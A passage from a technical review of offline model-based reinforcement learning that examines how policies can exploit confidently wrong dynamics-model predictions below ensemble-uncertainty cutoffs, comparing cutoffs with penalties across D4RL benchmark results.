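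The working version instead uses the disagreement between networks, which gives a lower bound on the larger error but no upper bound. If two networks' predictions are a distance D apart, at least one must be wrong by D/2 or more, but both can be wrong by any amount even when they coincide.

Disagreement and α are also in different units, since disagreement is a distance between predicted next states and α is a difference in probability. If both the environment and the model are deterministic, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the model's prediction is wrong, however small the error. Yu and colleagues give a version of their bound that uses distances between states, but it assumes a limit on how sharply a policy's value changes between nearby states, which they call "generally impossible to verify" in their setting. This assumption may fail for a walking robot, because a slight change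 in lean can determine whether it keeps walking or falls.

In practice, the altered task can still give a useful lower bound. Kidambi and colleagues tested several cutoffs on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and expressed each as a multiple of the highest disagreement on any recorded pair:

| Cutoff | Value in the altered task | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times the highest | 1,315 | 2,082 |
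| 0.5 times | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 times | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 times | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No cutoff | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With the cutoff set no higher than the largest recorded disagreement, the policy did better in reality than in the altered task. With the cutoff at five times that level, the policy's value was about 7 percent higher in the altered task than in reality. This is encouraging, but Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings by running policies in the real environment, which a learner limited to old records can't do.

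*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same disagreement rule to cut rollouts short. Without the rule, the trained policy did worse than the baseline. According to the paper, the rule ensures that a policy won't exploit the model where the ensemble disagrees. That guarantee doesn't cover places where the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

### When disagreement would bound the error

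*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studies why offline learners often do well even with wrong rewards. As part of its explanation, the paper analyzes variants of MOReL and MOPO that also learn the reward. It notes that a learner can't compute MOReL's ideal known region, which requires the true model.

An alternative test considers every model that fits the records almost as well as the best one. A state-action pair is known if no two of these models differ there by more than a cutoff ξ, counting both rewards and next states. If the true model is in the set, its distance from the learned model can't exceed the largest disagreement, so disagreement bounds the error. Disagreement among four trained networks doesn't guarantee such a bound, since the true model may be far from all of them.

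Li and colleagues prove that the variant's policy comes close to any comparison policy as data accumulate, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The true model is in the set, which a suitable tolerance for fit makes very likely.
- The data cover every pair that the comparison policy visits.
- The penalty for leaving the known region is large enough.
- The cutoff shrinks as the dataset grows.

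The last assumption balances two losses. A low cutoff excludes useful pairs, while a high one admits more error. Apart from constants, the bound is a/ξ + 2ξ, where ξ is the cutoff and a is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If a = 0.02, the best cutoff is 0.1 and the bound is 0.4. Halving the bound to 0.2 takes 16 times as much data, which reduces a to 0.005 and the best cutoff to 0.05.

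The proof also makes the known region very small. If the data-collection process never produces a pair, changing a model's reward for that pair doesn't affect how well the model fits the data. Two models in the set can then disagree by at least 1 about the pair, so any cutoff below 1 excludes it from the known region. Kidambi and colleagues present generalization to pairs outside the records as one of MOReL's strengths, but the guarantee in this analysis comes without that generalization.

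Li and colleagues say that a similar guarantee is possible for MOPO but omit the proof. The guarantee would require penalizing state-action pairs outside the data by an amount comparable to the largest possible return, which is 100 times the maximum reward when γ = 0.99. A soft penalty that large would work much like a hard cutoff.

### How an optimizer finds wrongly admitted states

An unbiased uncertainty estimate can still fail once an optimizer chooses among the states that pass the cutoff. In the earlier example, the predicted reward was 10u, the true reward was 10u − 16u², and a cutoff of 0.5 led the policy to u = 0.5, where the true reward was 1. Let u now be the value that a perfect estimate would give, and suppose the learner's estimate equals u plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

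A state with u = 0.7 should fail the test. It passes if its estimate is too low by at least 0.2, or two standard deviations, which happens with probability 0.023. Among 100 such states with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. If one does, the optimizer selects it over every correctly admitted state, because none of those has a predicted reward above 5. The policy's predicted reward is then 7, but its true reward is −0.84.

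A larger search makes the result worse:

| u | Predicted reward | True reward | Chance that one state passes | At least one of 100 | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 7 | −0.84 | 0.023 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 8 | −2.24 | 0.0013 | 0.13 | above 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.96 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.27 |

Most of the wrongly admitted states seem to lie just below the cutoff. For those with u = 0.7, the average estimate is 0.46, and 94 percent of the estimates fall between 0.4 and 0.5. A designer who records the estimated uncertainty would see a policy that stays just below the cutoff, although the true uncertainty is well above it. The networks don't change after training, so a state that passes once will pass on every later visit.

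All this can happen with an estimate that looks excellent on average, because an optimizer can still find the exceptions. In this example, the estimate's correlation with u is 0.94 if u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such failures are also consistent with claims in two papers. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* describes prediction error outside the data as typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. *UNIQ* (2026) calls ensemble spread a reliable proxy in regions unseen during training, although the scale of the spread depends on the task and needs calibration.

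Assuming independent errors probably overstates how often this happens. Nearby states share the same networks, so their estimates tend to be wrong together. If all 100 states had the same error, they would all pass with probability 0.023 and otherwise all fail. So the number of separate regions the search can reach matters more than the number of states. But a whole region of wrongly admitted states is easier to find and stay in than a single such state.

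If the errors are normal, a margin works well. Lowering the cutoff to 0.37 leaves about a 5 percent chance that any of the 100 states with u = 0.7 passes. With 10,000 such states, a cutoff of 0.26 gives the same chance.

A well-scaled soft penalty also reduces the damage. Suppose there are 100 states at each of the levels 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the penalty is 16 times the square of the estimate. The lowest of 100 estimates is typically about 0.25 too low, so the best penalized scores at the four levels are about 4.0, 4.0, 3.8 and 3.2. The optimizer tends to choose 0.5 or 0.6, where the true reward is 1 or 0.24. Both are far below the predicted score but better than the cutoff's usual result. This comparison gives the penalty an advantage because it assumes the designer knows the factor of 16.

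### The optimizer's curse

In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, selection alone made the chosen estimate too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the resulting disappointment "the optimizer's curse" in their paper of that title. Their illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, with independent estimates whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is the expected disappointment. With 100 options it would be about 2.5.

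Larger differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the separation between true values is 1, instead of the original 0.22. In that case, the decision maker still picks the best option 73 percent of the time, so disappointment doesn't mean that the choice was wrong.

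Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, trace the bias to Jensen's inequality. In terms of rewards, the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the highest estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's true value, and the chosen option's true value can't exceed that.

With a cutoff, the curse can come from errors in the constraint. In the worked example, the noise is in the estimate of u, not in the predicted reward. Passing the test requires underestimating u by about 0.24 on average, but the resulting disappointment is 7.84, because the cutoff was the only protection against a large error in the predicted reward.

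Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose experience suggests that unfamiliar states with high predicted rewards have u around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a state's estimate is 0.46 and its error has the same standard deviation, the adjusted value is halfway between the two, at 0.58, and the state fails the test. To pass, it would need an original estimate of 0.3 or lower, which has a chance of about 0.00003 if its true u is 0.7. But the adjustment depends on the prior, and the records may contain little about such states.

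Iyengar and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the data and remove it. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, their correction was accurate enough to identify the best setting for the optimizer, while the uncorrected average made the portfolios look better than they were. Their method assumes that the data come from the same distribution as the outcomes used to judge the decision. An offline learner doesn't have such data for the unfamiliar states its policy steers toward. Some methods in design optimization address this by recalibrating uncertainty at the points the optimizer chooses.

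### Errors far below the cutoff

With normal errors, the wrongly admitted states tend to gather just below the cutoff, but when the networks share a mistake, these states can be anywhere below it. Suppose a robot's sensors don't detect a wall, and all its recorded data come from one side of that wall. All the networks may learn that the robot moves smoothly and predict that it will continue through the wall. Their disagreement could be 0.1, far below a cutoff of 0.5, even though the prediction is completely wrong.

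*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that ensemble spread can validly bound the error only near the data. Farther away, the networks' predictions can degenerate and the bounds may become loose or invalid. The method therefore uses a separate score, called energy, to decide when to end rollouts, and relies on ensemble spread only where energy is low. Its performance guarantee requires the ensemble to be well calibrated only in that region. Tests on states that policies have sought out are needed to measure how often ensemble spread misses errors in practice.

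A margin does little against such misses. Suppose one in every 1,000 states has an estimate unrelated to its true uncertainty and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Among 10,000 states with u = 0.9, about ten have such an estimate, and about five of those pass a cutoff of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.37 still admits about four, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 99 percent.

A single uncertainty estimate that is too low can be enough to break the guarantee. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a completely wrong prediction at the first step can overstate a policy's value by up to 198, even if the model is perfect everywhere else.

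## Tests of uncertainty estimates on states that a policy has sought out

How often an ensemble is confident and wrong depends partly on which states the policy visits, so tests on ordinary records can be misleading. Lu, Ball and colleagues first measured this on policies that had exploited a learned model, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Uncertainty still ranked the model's errors fairly well, but the ranking was clearly worse than on ordinary records for one of the two simulated robots.

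### Replaying imagined steps in the simulator

The two robots were Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the records came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on one dataset.
2. Train policies in the learned model for 500 iterations, from four random seeds and without an uncertainty penalty.
3. Compare each policy's predicted return with its real return, and keep the five policies with the largest overestimates.
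4. Run these policies in the model and record the estimated uncertainty at every step.
5. Load each imagined state and action into the true simulator, and measure the distance between the real next state and the predicted one.

The simulator could compute a next state from almost any input, including states that a real robot might never reach. Only extreme values needed clipping.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues tested each ensemble on datasets that other policies had collected with the same robot. They report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if steps with higher uncertainty always have larger errors and about 0 if uncertainty and error are unrelated.

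| Uncertainty estimate | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest spread predicted by any member (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The ensemble standard deviation here combines disagreement between members with the randomness each member predicts. Two other estimates, which compare the members' full probability distributions, had almost no relation to error in HalfCheetah.

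If uncertainty and error follow a joint bell curve, the more uncertain of two randomly chosen steps has the larger error about 81 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.82, and about 72 percent of the time at 0.61. So after the correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.61 in HalfCheetah, the estimate is still useful, but it ranks about 50 percent more pairs in the wrong order. The ranking didn't get worse in Hopper, so optimization doesn't always harm it.

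These figures may overstate how well the estimates work, because the policies were trained without a penalty or a cutoff. Training under a cutoff favors states whose errors the estimate misses.

### Uncertainty as a detector of large errors

A cutoff only has to separate large errors from the rest, not rank every error. Lu and colleagues had noticed that errors in a rollout tend to come in spikes, after which the predictions often become accurate again. They therefore also tested how well uncertainty identified the steps with errors above the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile.

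One measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen large-error step has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen other step. Guessing gives 0.5. The other measure, average precision, summarizes the share of flagged steps that are large errors across all uncertainty thresholds. A lower threshold flags more steps and finds more of the errors, usually with more false alarms. Guessing gives an average precision equal to the frequency of large errors.

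| Errors above | AUC | Average precision | Average precision from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 95th percentile | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 99th percentile | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

These are the results for ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots and all datasets. MOReL's measure did almost equally well.

Average precision falls partly because large errors become rarer. Suppose a threshold flags 80 percent of large errors and 10 percent of other steps. If 100 of 1,000 steps are large errors, it flags 80 of them and 90 other steps, for a precision of 47 percent. If only ten are large errors, it flags eight of them and 99 other steps, and precision falls to about 7 percent although the detector is no worse. As a multiple of the chance level, average precision in the table improves from 5.5 to 25.

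For a hard cutoff, a false alarm removes an accurate state from the known region, while a missed error leaves an inaccurate one inside it. Neither measure gives the number of misses at a particular cutoff, but a rough calculation is possible. Assume that the uncertainties of large-error steps and of other steps follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.90. Of 1,000 steps, 100 are large errors, and the cutoff excludes the 100 most uncertain steps:

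| Steps, by estimated uncertainty | Number of steps | Large errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 100 | about 56 |
| Just below the cutoff | 100 | about 20 |
| Further below | 800 | about 24 |

Large errors are most concentrated just below the cutoff, where they occur in a fifth of steps, compared with 3 percent further down. But more than half of the large errors that the cutoff misses are further down, because many more steps fall there. A policy that seeks out overstated rewards could end up in either region.

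### How a confident prediction can be wrong

A neural network turns its input into internal features and makes its prediction from those. Sometimes it gives very different inputs nearly the same features, a fault known as feature collapse. If every member of an ensemble gives an unfamiliar state nearly the same features as a familiar one, the members may all agree on the wrong prediction.

Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty is better at detecting prediction errors than at detecting distance from the data. At the 90th percentile, the AUC was 0.90 when they labeled the steps with the largest errors and 0.79 when they labeled the steps farthest from any recorded state-action pair. They suggest that feature collapse explains the difference.

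Low uncertainty far from the data is sometimes correct. If a robot's joints obey the same physics at a new speed, a network that has learned the pattern can predict the motion correctly without data at that speed. In one Hopper rollout, Lu and colleagues found a stretch far from the data where the predictions were accurate, and another close to the data where they were wrong. A cutoff based on distance would have favored the inaccurate one. In the same rollout, the ensemble's variance followed the true error more closely than the other uncertainty estimates did.

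Some methods estimate uncertainty from distance to the recorded data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates model error from the average distance to the nearest recorded state-action pairs. It warns that straight-line distance is usually a bad choice, since two images can differ in many pixels without differing in anything that matters, so it measures distance in a learned feature space. That space could have its own feature collapse. *SUMO* (2024) also searches the records for near neighbors, but uses them to estimate the mismatch between the model's transitions and the true ones. It argues against ensembles because their spread only approximates the error bound that the theory calls for.

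Members of an ensemble can also make the same errors because they share parameters. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a model of a four-legged robot from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). The model's five ensemble members have small, separate prediction heads but share one network, so 89 percent of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. If the shared network discards a piece of information, the heads' predictions cannot disagree about it.

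Singh rebuilt the model and compared an ensemble of heads on a common network with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. On held-out data, the mean squared error of a single step was 7.6 times what the spread implied for the heads and 2.6 times for the separate networks, but these figures come from only four independent trajectories. In a comparison with 20 trajectories, separate training reduced the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps by a factor of 1.8. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so independence may not explain the whole gain.

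Even the spread between separate networks can't measure an error that comes from the design they share, so adding members to an ensemble has limits. *HopCast* (2025) reports that uncertainty rises as an ensemble grows and then levels off, in some cases while the model is still overconfident. Lu and colleagues found no single ensemble size that worked best across robots, datasets and estimates.

### Good rankings with the wrong scale

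Singh found that the released four-legged robot model ranked its errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over the first 100 steps of a forecast. Singh replayed recorded actions and trained no policy, so this result doesn't test states that a policy sought out. The released model may also have been trained on the same records.

The size of the disagreement was much less accurate. After a single step, the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement. Only 16 percent of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 percent expected if the spread were correct and errors followed a bell curve.

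Lowering the cutoff would easily correct a constant mismatch, but in this model the factor needed to bring coverage up to 68 percent rose from 6.6 at the first step to 31 over the first 100 steps. One reason is that the released code feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them, so their errors accumulate without making their predictions diverge. When each member continued from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Singh points out that a one-step penalty was not meant to measure accumulated error. A one-step cutoff doesn't measure it either, so a rollout can stay below the cutoff at every step and still end up far from where the real robot would be.

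Rescaling also left too many large errors. With a separate factor for each forecast length, about the right share of true values fell within one standard deviation. Over 100 steps, though, about 16 percent of errors were larger than two corrected standard deviations, roughly three times the 5 percent expected from a normal distribution. A margin below the cutoff therefore gives less protection against these errors than against normally distributed ones.

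Ni and colleagues report a similar link between uncertainty and accumulated error, with a correlation of 0.80 in 200 HalfCheetah rollouts that ran without an uncertainty cutoff. A cutoff would have stopped the rollouts before they reached the regions of high error. The researchers tested the model on its own training data, which makes the task easier.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from a single network by randomly switching off parts of it and measuring how much its predictions vary between passes. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) used the same method to calibrate a cutoff for this estimator at three dropout rates, and got thresholds of 0.08, 0.18 and 0.38. The cutoff only became clearly active at the highest rate. They preferred an ensemble because it doesn't depend on a dropout rate.

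A network can also predict its own spread, as in MOPO, but the result depends on the training objective. In the four-legged robot model, training draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and penalizes its squared distance from the true value y. For a predicted average μ and spread σ, the expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ².

Setting σ to zero always lowers this penalty, however wrong μ is. Singh found that the released model's predicted spread had shrunk to about 1/1,800 of the error. That model's policy training uses disagreement instead of the predicted spread, but a MOPO-style penalty based on the spread would have been close to zero everywhere.

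Two studies from 2026 tracked uncertainty during policy training. Zymla and colleagues found that a policy without a penalty earned more imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. Raising the penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated performance, so disagreement must carry some information about the errors that the unpenalized policy exploited. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* reports that spikes in uncertainty coincided with drops in estimated value. This pattern is consistent with the paper's suggestion that the policy had strayed from the data, but it doesn't measure prediction error.

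### Near the cutoff or throughout the known region

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) take the most favorable view of cutoffs in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. They argue that the model's error is low throughout the known region, which they call the "certain area". In their illustration, maps of true error and estimated uncertainty look much alike, with both low near the training data and high away from it. The argument assumes that the networks have enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. This assumption fails when all members share a mistake.

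Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, offer some evidence that the uncertainty estimate gets worse towards the edge of the data. In a simulated maze, they grouped held-out locations by their distance from an expert's recorded path and compared disagreement with the error of 15-step predictions. Close to the path, error rose with disagreement. At intermediate and large distances, the relation was weaker, and more disagreement didn't always mean more error.

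This only weakly supports the claim that estimates are least reliable near the cutoff. Distance from the expert isn't the same as uncertainty, and the model had trained on data from its own exploration, so some locations far from the expert may have been familiar. The ten members were also heads on a common network. Two policies collected the training data, but neither had been optimized against a cutoff.

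A weaker correlation between uncertainty and error near the cutoff would be hard to interpret. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 overall and the estimate is equally reliable everywhere. Among steps between the 80th and 90th percentiles of uncertainty, the correlation would be only about 0.1, because their uncertainties are nearly equal and most of the remaining variation in error is noise. A fair test has to compare the size of the errors with the size the estimate implies.

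*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in rare, safety-critical groups of states. It recommends comparing uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with uncertainty just before a constraint violation. If the two are about the same, no cutoff can stop the violations without also excluding the harmless states.

On balance, the evidence suggests that confident errors occur throughout the known region, not only at its edge. Feature collapse, missing information and an unsuitable network design can all produce agreement on a wrong answer at any level of uncertainty. Large errors are probably most frequent just below the cutoff, but any estimate that ranks errors well would produce that pattern. Lowering the cutoff should therefore remove many errors but leave some of the most confident ones.

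None of these studies replayed the steps of a policy trained under a hard cutoff. Replaying them would allow a direct comparison of states the policy sought out with ordinary held-out states that have the same estimated uncertainty. If the policy's states had larger errors at every level of uncertainty, the optimizer would be finding confident mistakes throughout the known region. If the difference appeared only near the cutoff, the uncertainty estimate would be failing specifically there.

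## Training experiments: cutoffs compared with penalties

In the first benchmark results, MOReL, which uses a hard cutoff, averaged 64.4 across 12 D4RL datasets, while MOPO, which uses a penalty, averaged 36.6. In later experiments, tuning the penalty closed that gap, and some newer methods use both a cutoff and a penalty. Almost all of this evidence is final scores, which can show that a safeguard helped but not where the policy settled.

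### MOReL's early lead

On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The 12 datasets cover three robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Walker2d has two legs, and its episodes end if it falls, as Hopper's do. Each robot has four datasets: "random" comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one, "medium-replay" from the experience gathered while training that policy, and "medium-expert" from a mix of medium and expert behavior.

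In the comparison by Kidambi and colleagues, MOReL's lead over MOPO came entirely from Hopper and Walker2d, the two robots that can fall. MOReL won on all eight datasets for those robots, once by 85 points, but lost on all four HalfCheetah datasets.

Kidambi and colleagues also tracked each policy's real value and its value in the altered task, where unknown pairs lead to HALT. The value in the altered task never substantially exceeded the real value, and real performance improved almost steadily. The unguarded learner's performance often fell after a few hundred updates, but it still did about as well as two earlier methods that use no dynamics model.

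This limits how much harm boundary hugging can have done. If the policies had collected large overstated rewards just below the cutoff, their value in the altered task should have exceeded their real value. But the comparison can miss smaller effects, because every accidental crossing also lowers a policy's value in the altered task, which can hide some of the overstatement. The comparison also doesn't show whether a policy spent its time near the cutoff or far from it.

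### Tuning the penalty

The original comparison favored MOReL. Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL's scores came from a later version of the datasets, with better-performing data, while MOPO's came from the first. When Zhang and colleagues retrained MOPO on the later version, it averaged 49.4, which closes nearly half of the gap.

MOPO's settings explain much of the rest. Yu and colleagues tried only 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight λ and the number of steps in a rollout. Lu and colleagues searched a much wider range separately for each dataset, with rollouts of up to 50 steps, and also varied the ensemble size and the uncertainty estimate. With their tuned penalty, the average score on the older data was 65.2.

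| Method | Data version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Later | 40.3 | 87.8 | 65.1 | 64.4 |
| MOPO, original scores | First | 48.3 | 32.7 | 28.8 | 36.6 |
| MOPO, retrained by Zhang and colleagues | Later | 62.1 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| Penalty tuned by Lu and colleagues | First | 59.9 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 65.2 |

The largest gains came from settings far outside the original range. On Hopper's medium-expert data, a λ of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps raised the score from 24.9 to 105.8, close to MOReL's 108.7. A penalty can therefore work well on this data, and MOPO's poor result came from how it used one. But tuning didn't help everywhere. On Hopper's random data, the tuned penalty scored only 12.1, compared with MOReL's 53.6.

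An average of 65.2 is also hard to reach in practice, since a learner limited to previously recorded data can't test dozens of settings in the real environment. Lu and colleagues averaged 49.0 with a single setup for all 12 datasets, and 57.8 when they picked the better of two setups for each dataset. The single setup adjusted λ during training to meet a fixed target, so it worked more like a limit on average uncertainty than a fixed penalty. Kidambi and colleagues also tuned MOReL, using performance in the real environment to help choose its cutoff.

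The scores don't show whether cutoffs or penalties work better. The difference between 64.4 and 65.2 is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the two methods used different training data and policy optimizers.

In theory, the penalty also limits uncertainty. Yu and colleagues prove that the return of MOPO's policy is at least that of any policy whose average estimated error is at most δ, minus a loss that grows with δ. The best guarantee comes from the δ that balances the risk of model error against the gain from leaving the recorded behavior. The designer doesn't have to choose δ, whereas a cutoff requires choosing a limit in advance.

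### Cutoffs with a penalty below them

TATU, a method by Zhang and colleagues, adds a cutoff to MOPO. It sums the uncertainty along each rollout and stops the rollout when the total exceeds 1/α times the highest uncertainty of any single recorded step. Rollouts in the main experiments last at most five steps, so with α = 2, a rollout can reach full length only if its average uncertainty per step is at most a tenth of the recorded maximum.

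The combination averaged 71.3, compared with 49.4 for MOPO alone on the same data. It raised the score on nine of the 12 datasets, with the largest gain on Hopper's medium-replay data, from 32.7 to 104.4. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the score fell from 73.1 to 61.9.

This is better evidence for cutoffs than MOReL's lead, because both sides used the same penalty and data. It still doesn't show that a penalty needs a cutoff, since Lu and colleagues scored 90.8 on the older version of Hopper's medium-replay data by tuning only the penalty. Stopping a rollout early can also change how the learner values the state where the rollout stops, separately from any effect of avoiding uncertainty.

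Zhang and colleagues varied the cutoff on Hopper's medium-replay data, first with MOPO and then with TD3+BC, a method that normally learns from the records without a dynamics model:

| α | Highest total uncertainty allowed, relative to the recorded maximum | Score with MOPO | Score with TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101.4 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 104.4 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 98.7 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 96.4 | 61.9 |
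| 5 | 1/5 | 52.8 | 58.6 |

Only the MOPO results are relevant to whether policies settle just below the cutoff. In the TD3+BC runs, the model just supplied extra training data. A separate network, trained to imitate the records, chose the actions in the model's rollouts, so those rollouts involved no optimization against the cutoff.

With MOPO, making the cutoff four times as loose (α = 1 instead of 4) changed the score by only five points. If the policy had been exploiting model errors just below the cutoff, loosening it should have hurt the score more. The penalty may have kept the policy away from the cutoff at all of these settings. At α = 5, the score fell by almost half and varied widely between runs, probably because too few imagined steps remained after the cutoff. The test covers only one dataset. It also doesn't include a version with the cutoff but no penalty, so it can't separate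 their effects.

*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) describes MoMo, a method that puts more pressure on the policy below the cutoff. MoMo replaces the ensemble with a single dynamics model and a separate network that rates how closely a state-action pair resembles the recorded data, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a close match). It multiplies the ratings along a rollout and stops the rollout when the product falls below 0.95. Five steps rated 0.99 would keep the product just above that limit.

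The ratings also affect training below the cutoff. The policy gets credit for choosing actions with high ratings, and a value penalty lowers the estimated value of future actions with low ratings. MoMo averaged 80.9 on the 12 datasets. A version without imagined rollouts averaged 73.1, so most of the score didn't depend on the dynamics model or the cutoff.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt found that scores fell across the six datasets they tested when they loosened the cutoff from 0.95 towards 0.80, while tightening it to 0.98 made relatively little difference. They attribute the losses to overestimated action values that spread through training. MoMo's rating network also extrapolates poorly to unfamiliar states, where it can rate the wrong actions too highly. A looser cutoff may therefore have weakened the pressure meant to protect the policy below it.

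Removing the value penalty while keeping the cutoff and the preference for familiar actions lowered the average score from 80.9 to 70.7. Scores fell on 10 of the 12 datasets, including a drop from 104.0 to 68.1 on Hopper's medium-replay data. The drop fits the suspicion that a cutoff leaves harmful overestimates in the permitted region, but it doesn't prove that the dynamics model caused them, because the value penalty also corrects overestimates that arise when the learner evaluates new actions at recorded states.

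### The pull towards uncertain states

Two studies from 2026 show more clearly what a safeguard has to resist. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies MOReL's disagreement rule to a planner that starts from a trained policy and searches for better actions at each step. To find actions that still work if the robot's physics changes, the planner shifts every predicted state slightly in the direction that lowers its estimated value. Both the search and the shifts can lead to states unlike those the model was trained on.

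On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the planner improved robustness with the cutoff but did worse than its starting policy without it. The experiment shows that this planner needed a safeguard, but it didn't test a penalty.

To set the cutoff, the researchers enlarged the shifts until performance under normal conditions collapsed, lowered the cutoff to restore it, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. The final cutoffs were 0.05 for Reacher and 5.0 for Hopper. Because the procedure lowers the cutoff only after a failure, it probably ends near the loosest value that works. If so, even a small underestimate of uncertainty could matter.

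The experiment by Zymla and colleagues on a four-legged robot comes closer to measuring whether policies settle just below a cutoff. Removing the penalty raised both the policy's imagined reward and its uncertainty, so the best predicted return was still rising with uncertainty where the penalized policies stopped. A hard cutoff in that range would probably have constrained the policy, but average uncertainty can't show whether the policy would have settled right at the cutoff.

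Zymla and colleagues used a cutoff only while training the dynamics model. Policies trained in that model did about as well as policies trained in a model that had been trained on forecasts of one fixed length. The cutoff helped by starting with short forecasts and lengthening them as the model improved. When the researchers repeated the same sequence of forecast lengths without checking uncertainty, the model was just as accurate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a policy behaves when a cutoff restricts it.

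### Staying inside the data with the wrong reward

A safeguard also creates pressure in the opposite direction, which Li and colleagues call the "survival instinct." Offline algorithms that assign low values to unfamiliar outcomes learn to stay within the data over the long term, even when that means less reward.

The experiments used wrong rewards to isolate this effect. One version set every reward to zero, another drew each reward at random between 0 and 1, and a third reversed the sign of the true reward. The experiments covered about 16,000 policies, trained with five algorithms on tasks that included robot locomotion and moving objects with a robot arm.

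For the Hopper and Walker2d runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the recorded steps in which the robot fell, so falling took the robot into states the data didn't cover. The table gives Hopper results for ATAC, one of the five algorithms. The true-reward row in the table also comes from data without the falls. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Training | Medium: score | Medium: steps before falling | Medium-replay: score | Medium-replay: steps before falling |
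|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 88.1 | 840 | 99.4 | 1,000 |
| Zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 | 65.7 | 905 |
| Random reward | 92.3 | 999 | 77.2 | 909 |
| Reversed reward | 91.5 | 998 | 48.1 | 910 |
| Imitation of the records | 53.3 | 541 | 26.7 | 345 |

On the medium data, a policy trained to minimize the true reward scored higher than one trained to maximize it. The longest episodes in this data are also the best, so a policy that stays within the data for as long as possible ends up hopping well. Imitation doesn't have the same effect, because copying a recorded action can still lead to a fall a few steps later.

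The medium-replay data offer more ways to stay upright, some of them poor, so training requires the true reward to separate the good ones from the poor ones. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, and staying within the data doesn't indicate which behavior is good. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better on HalfCheetah than imitation or the recorded policies.

Two features of the design make the results look somewhat stronger than they are. Li and colleagues tuned most of the algorithms separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, using the true score to choose among up to four settings, which a designer with only wrong rewards couldn't do. Also, none of the five algorithms trains its policy in a learned dynamics model, so the experiments leave out MOReL and MOPO, which the paper's proof covers.

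The tendency to stay within the data isn't reliable enough to guarantee safety. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets before training. ATAC then stayed within the benchmark's safety limit on nine of them. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its total cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. The researchers suspect that those datasets make it hard to learn any safe policy, since specialized methods also did poorly on them.

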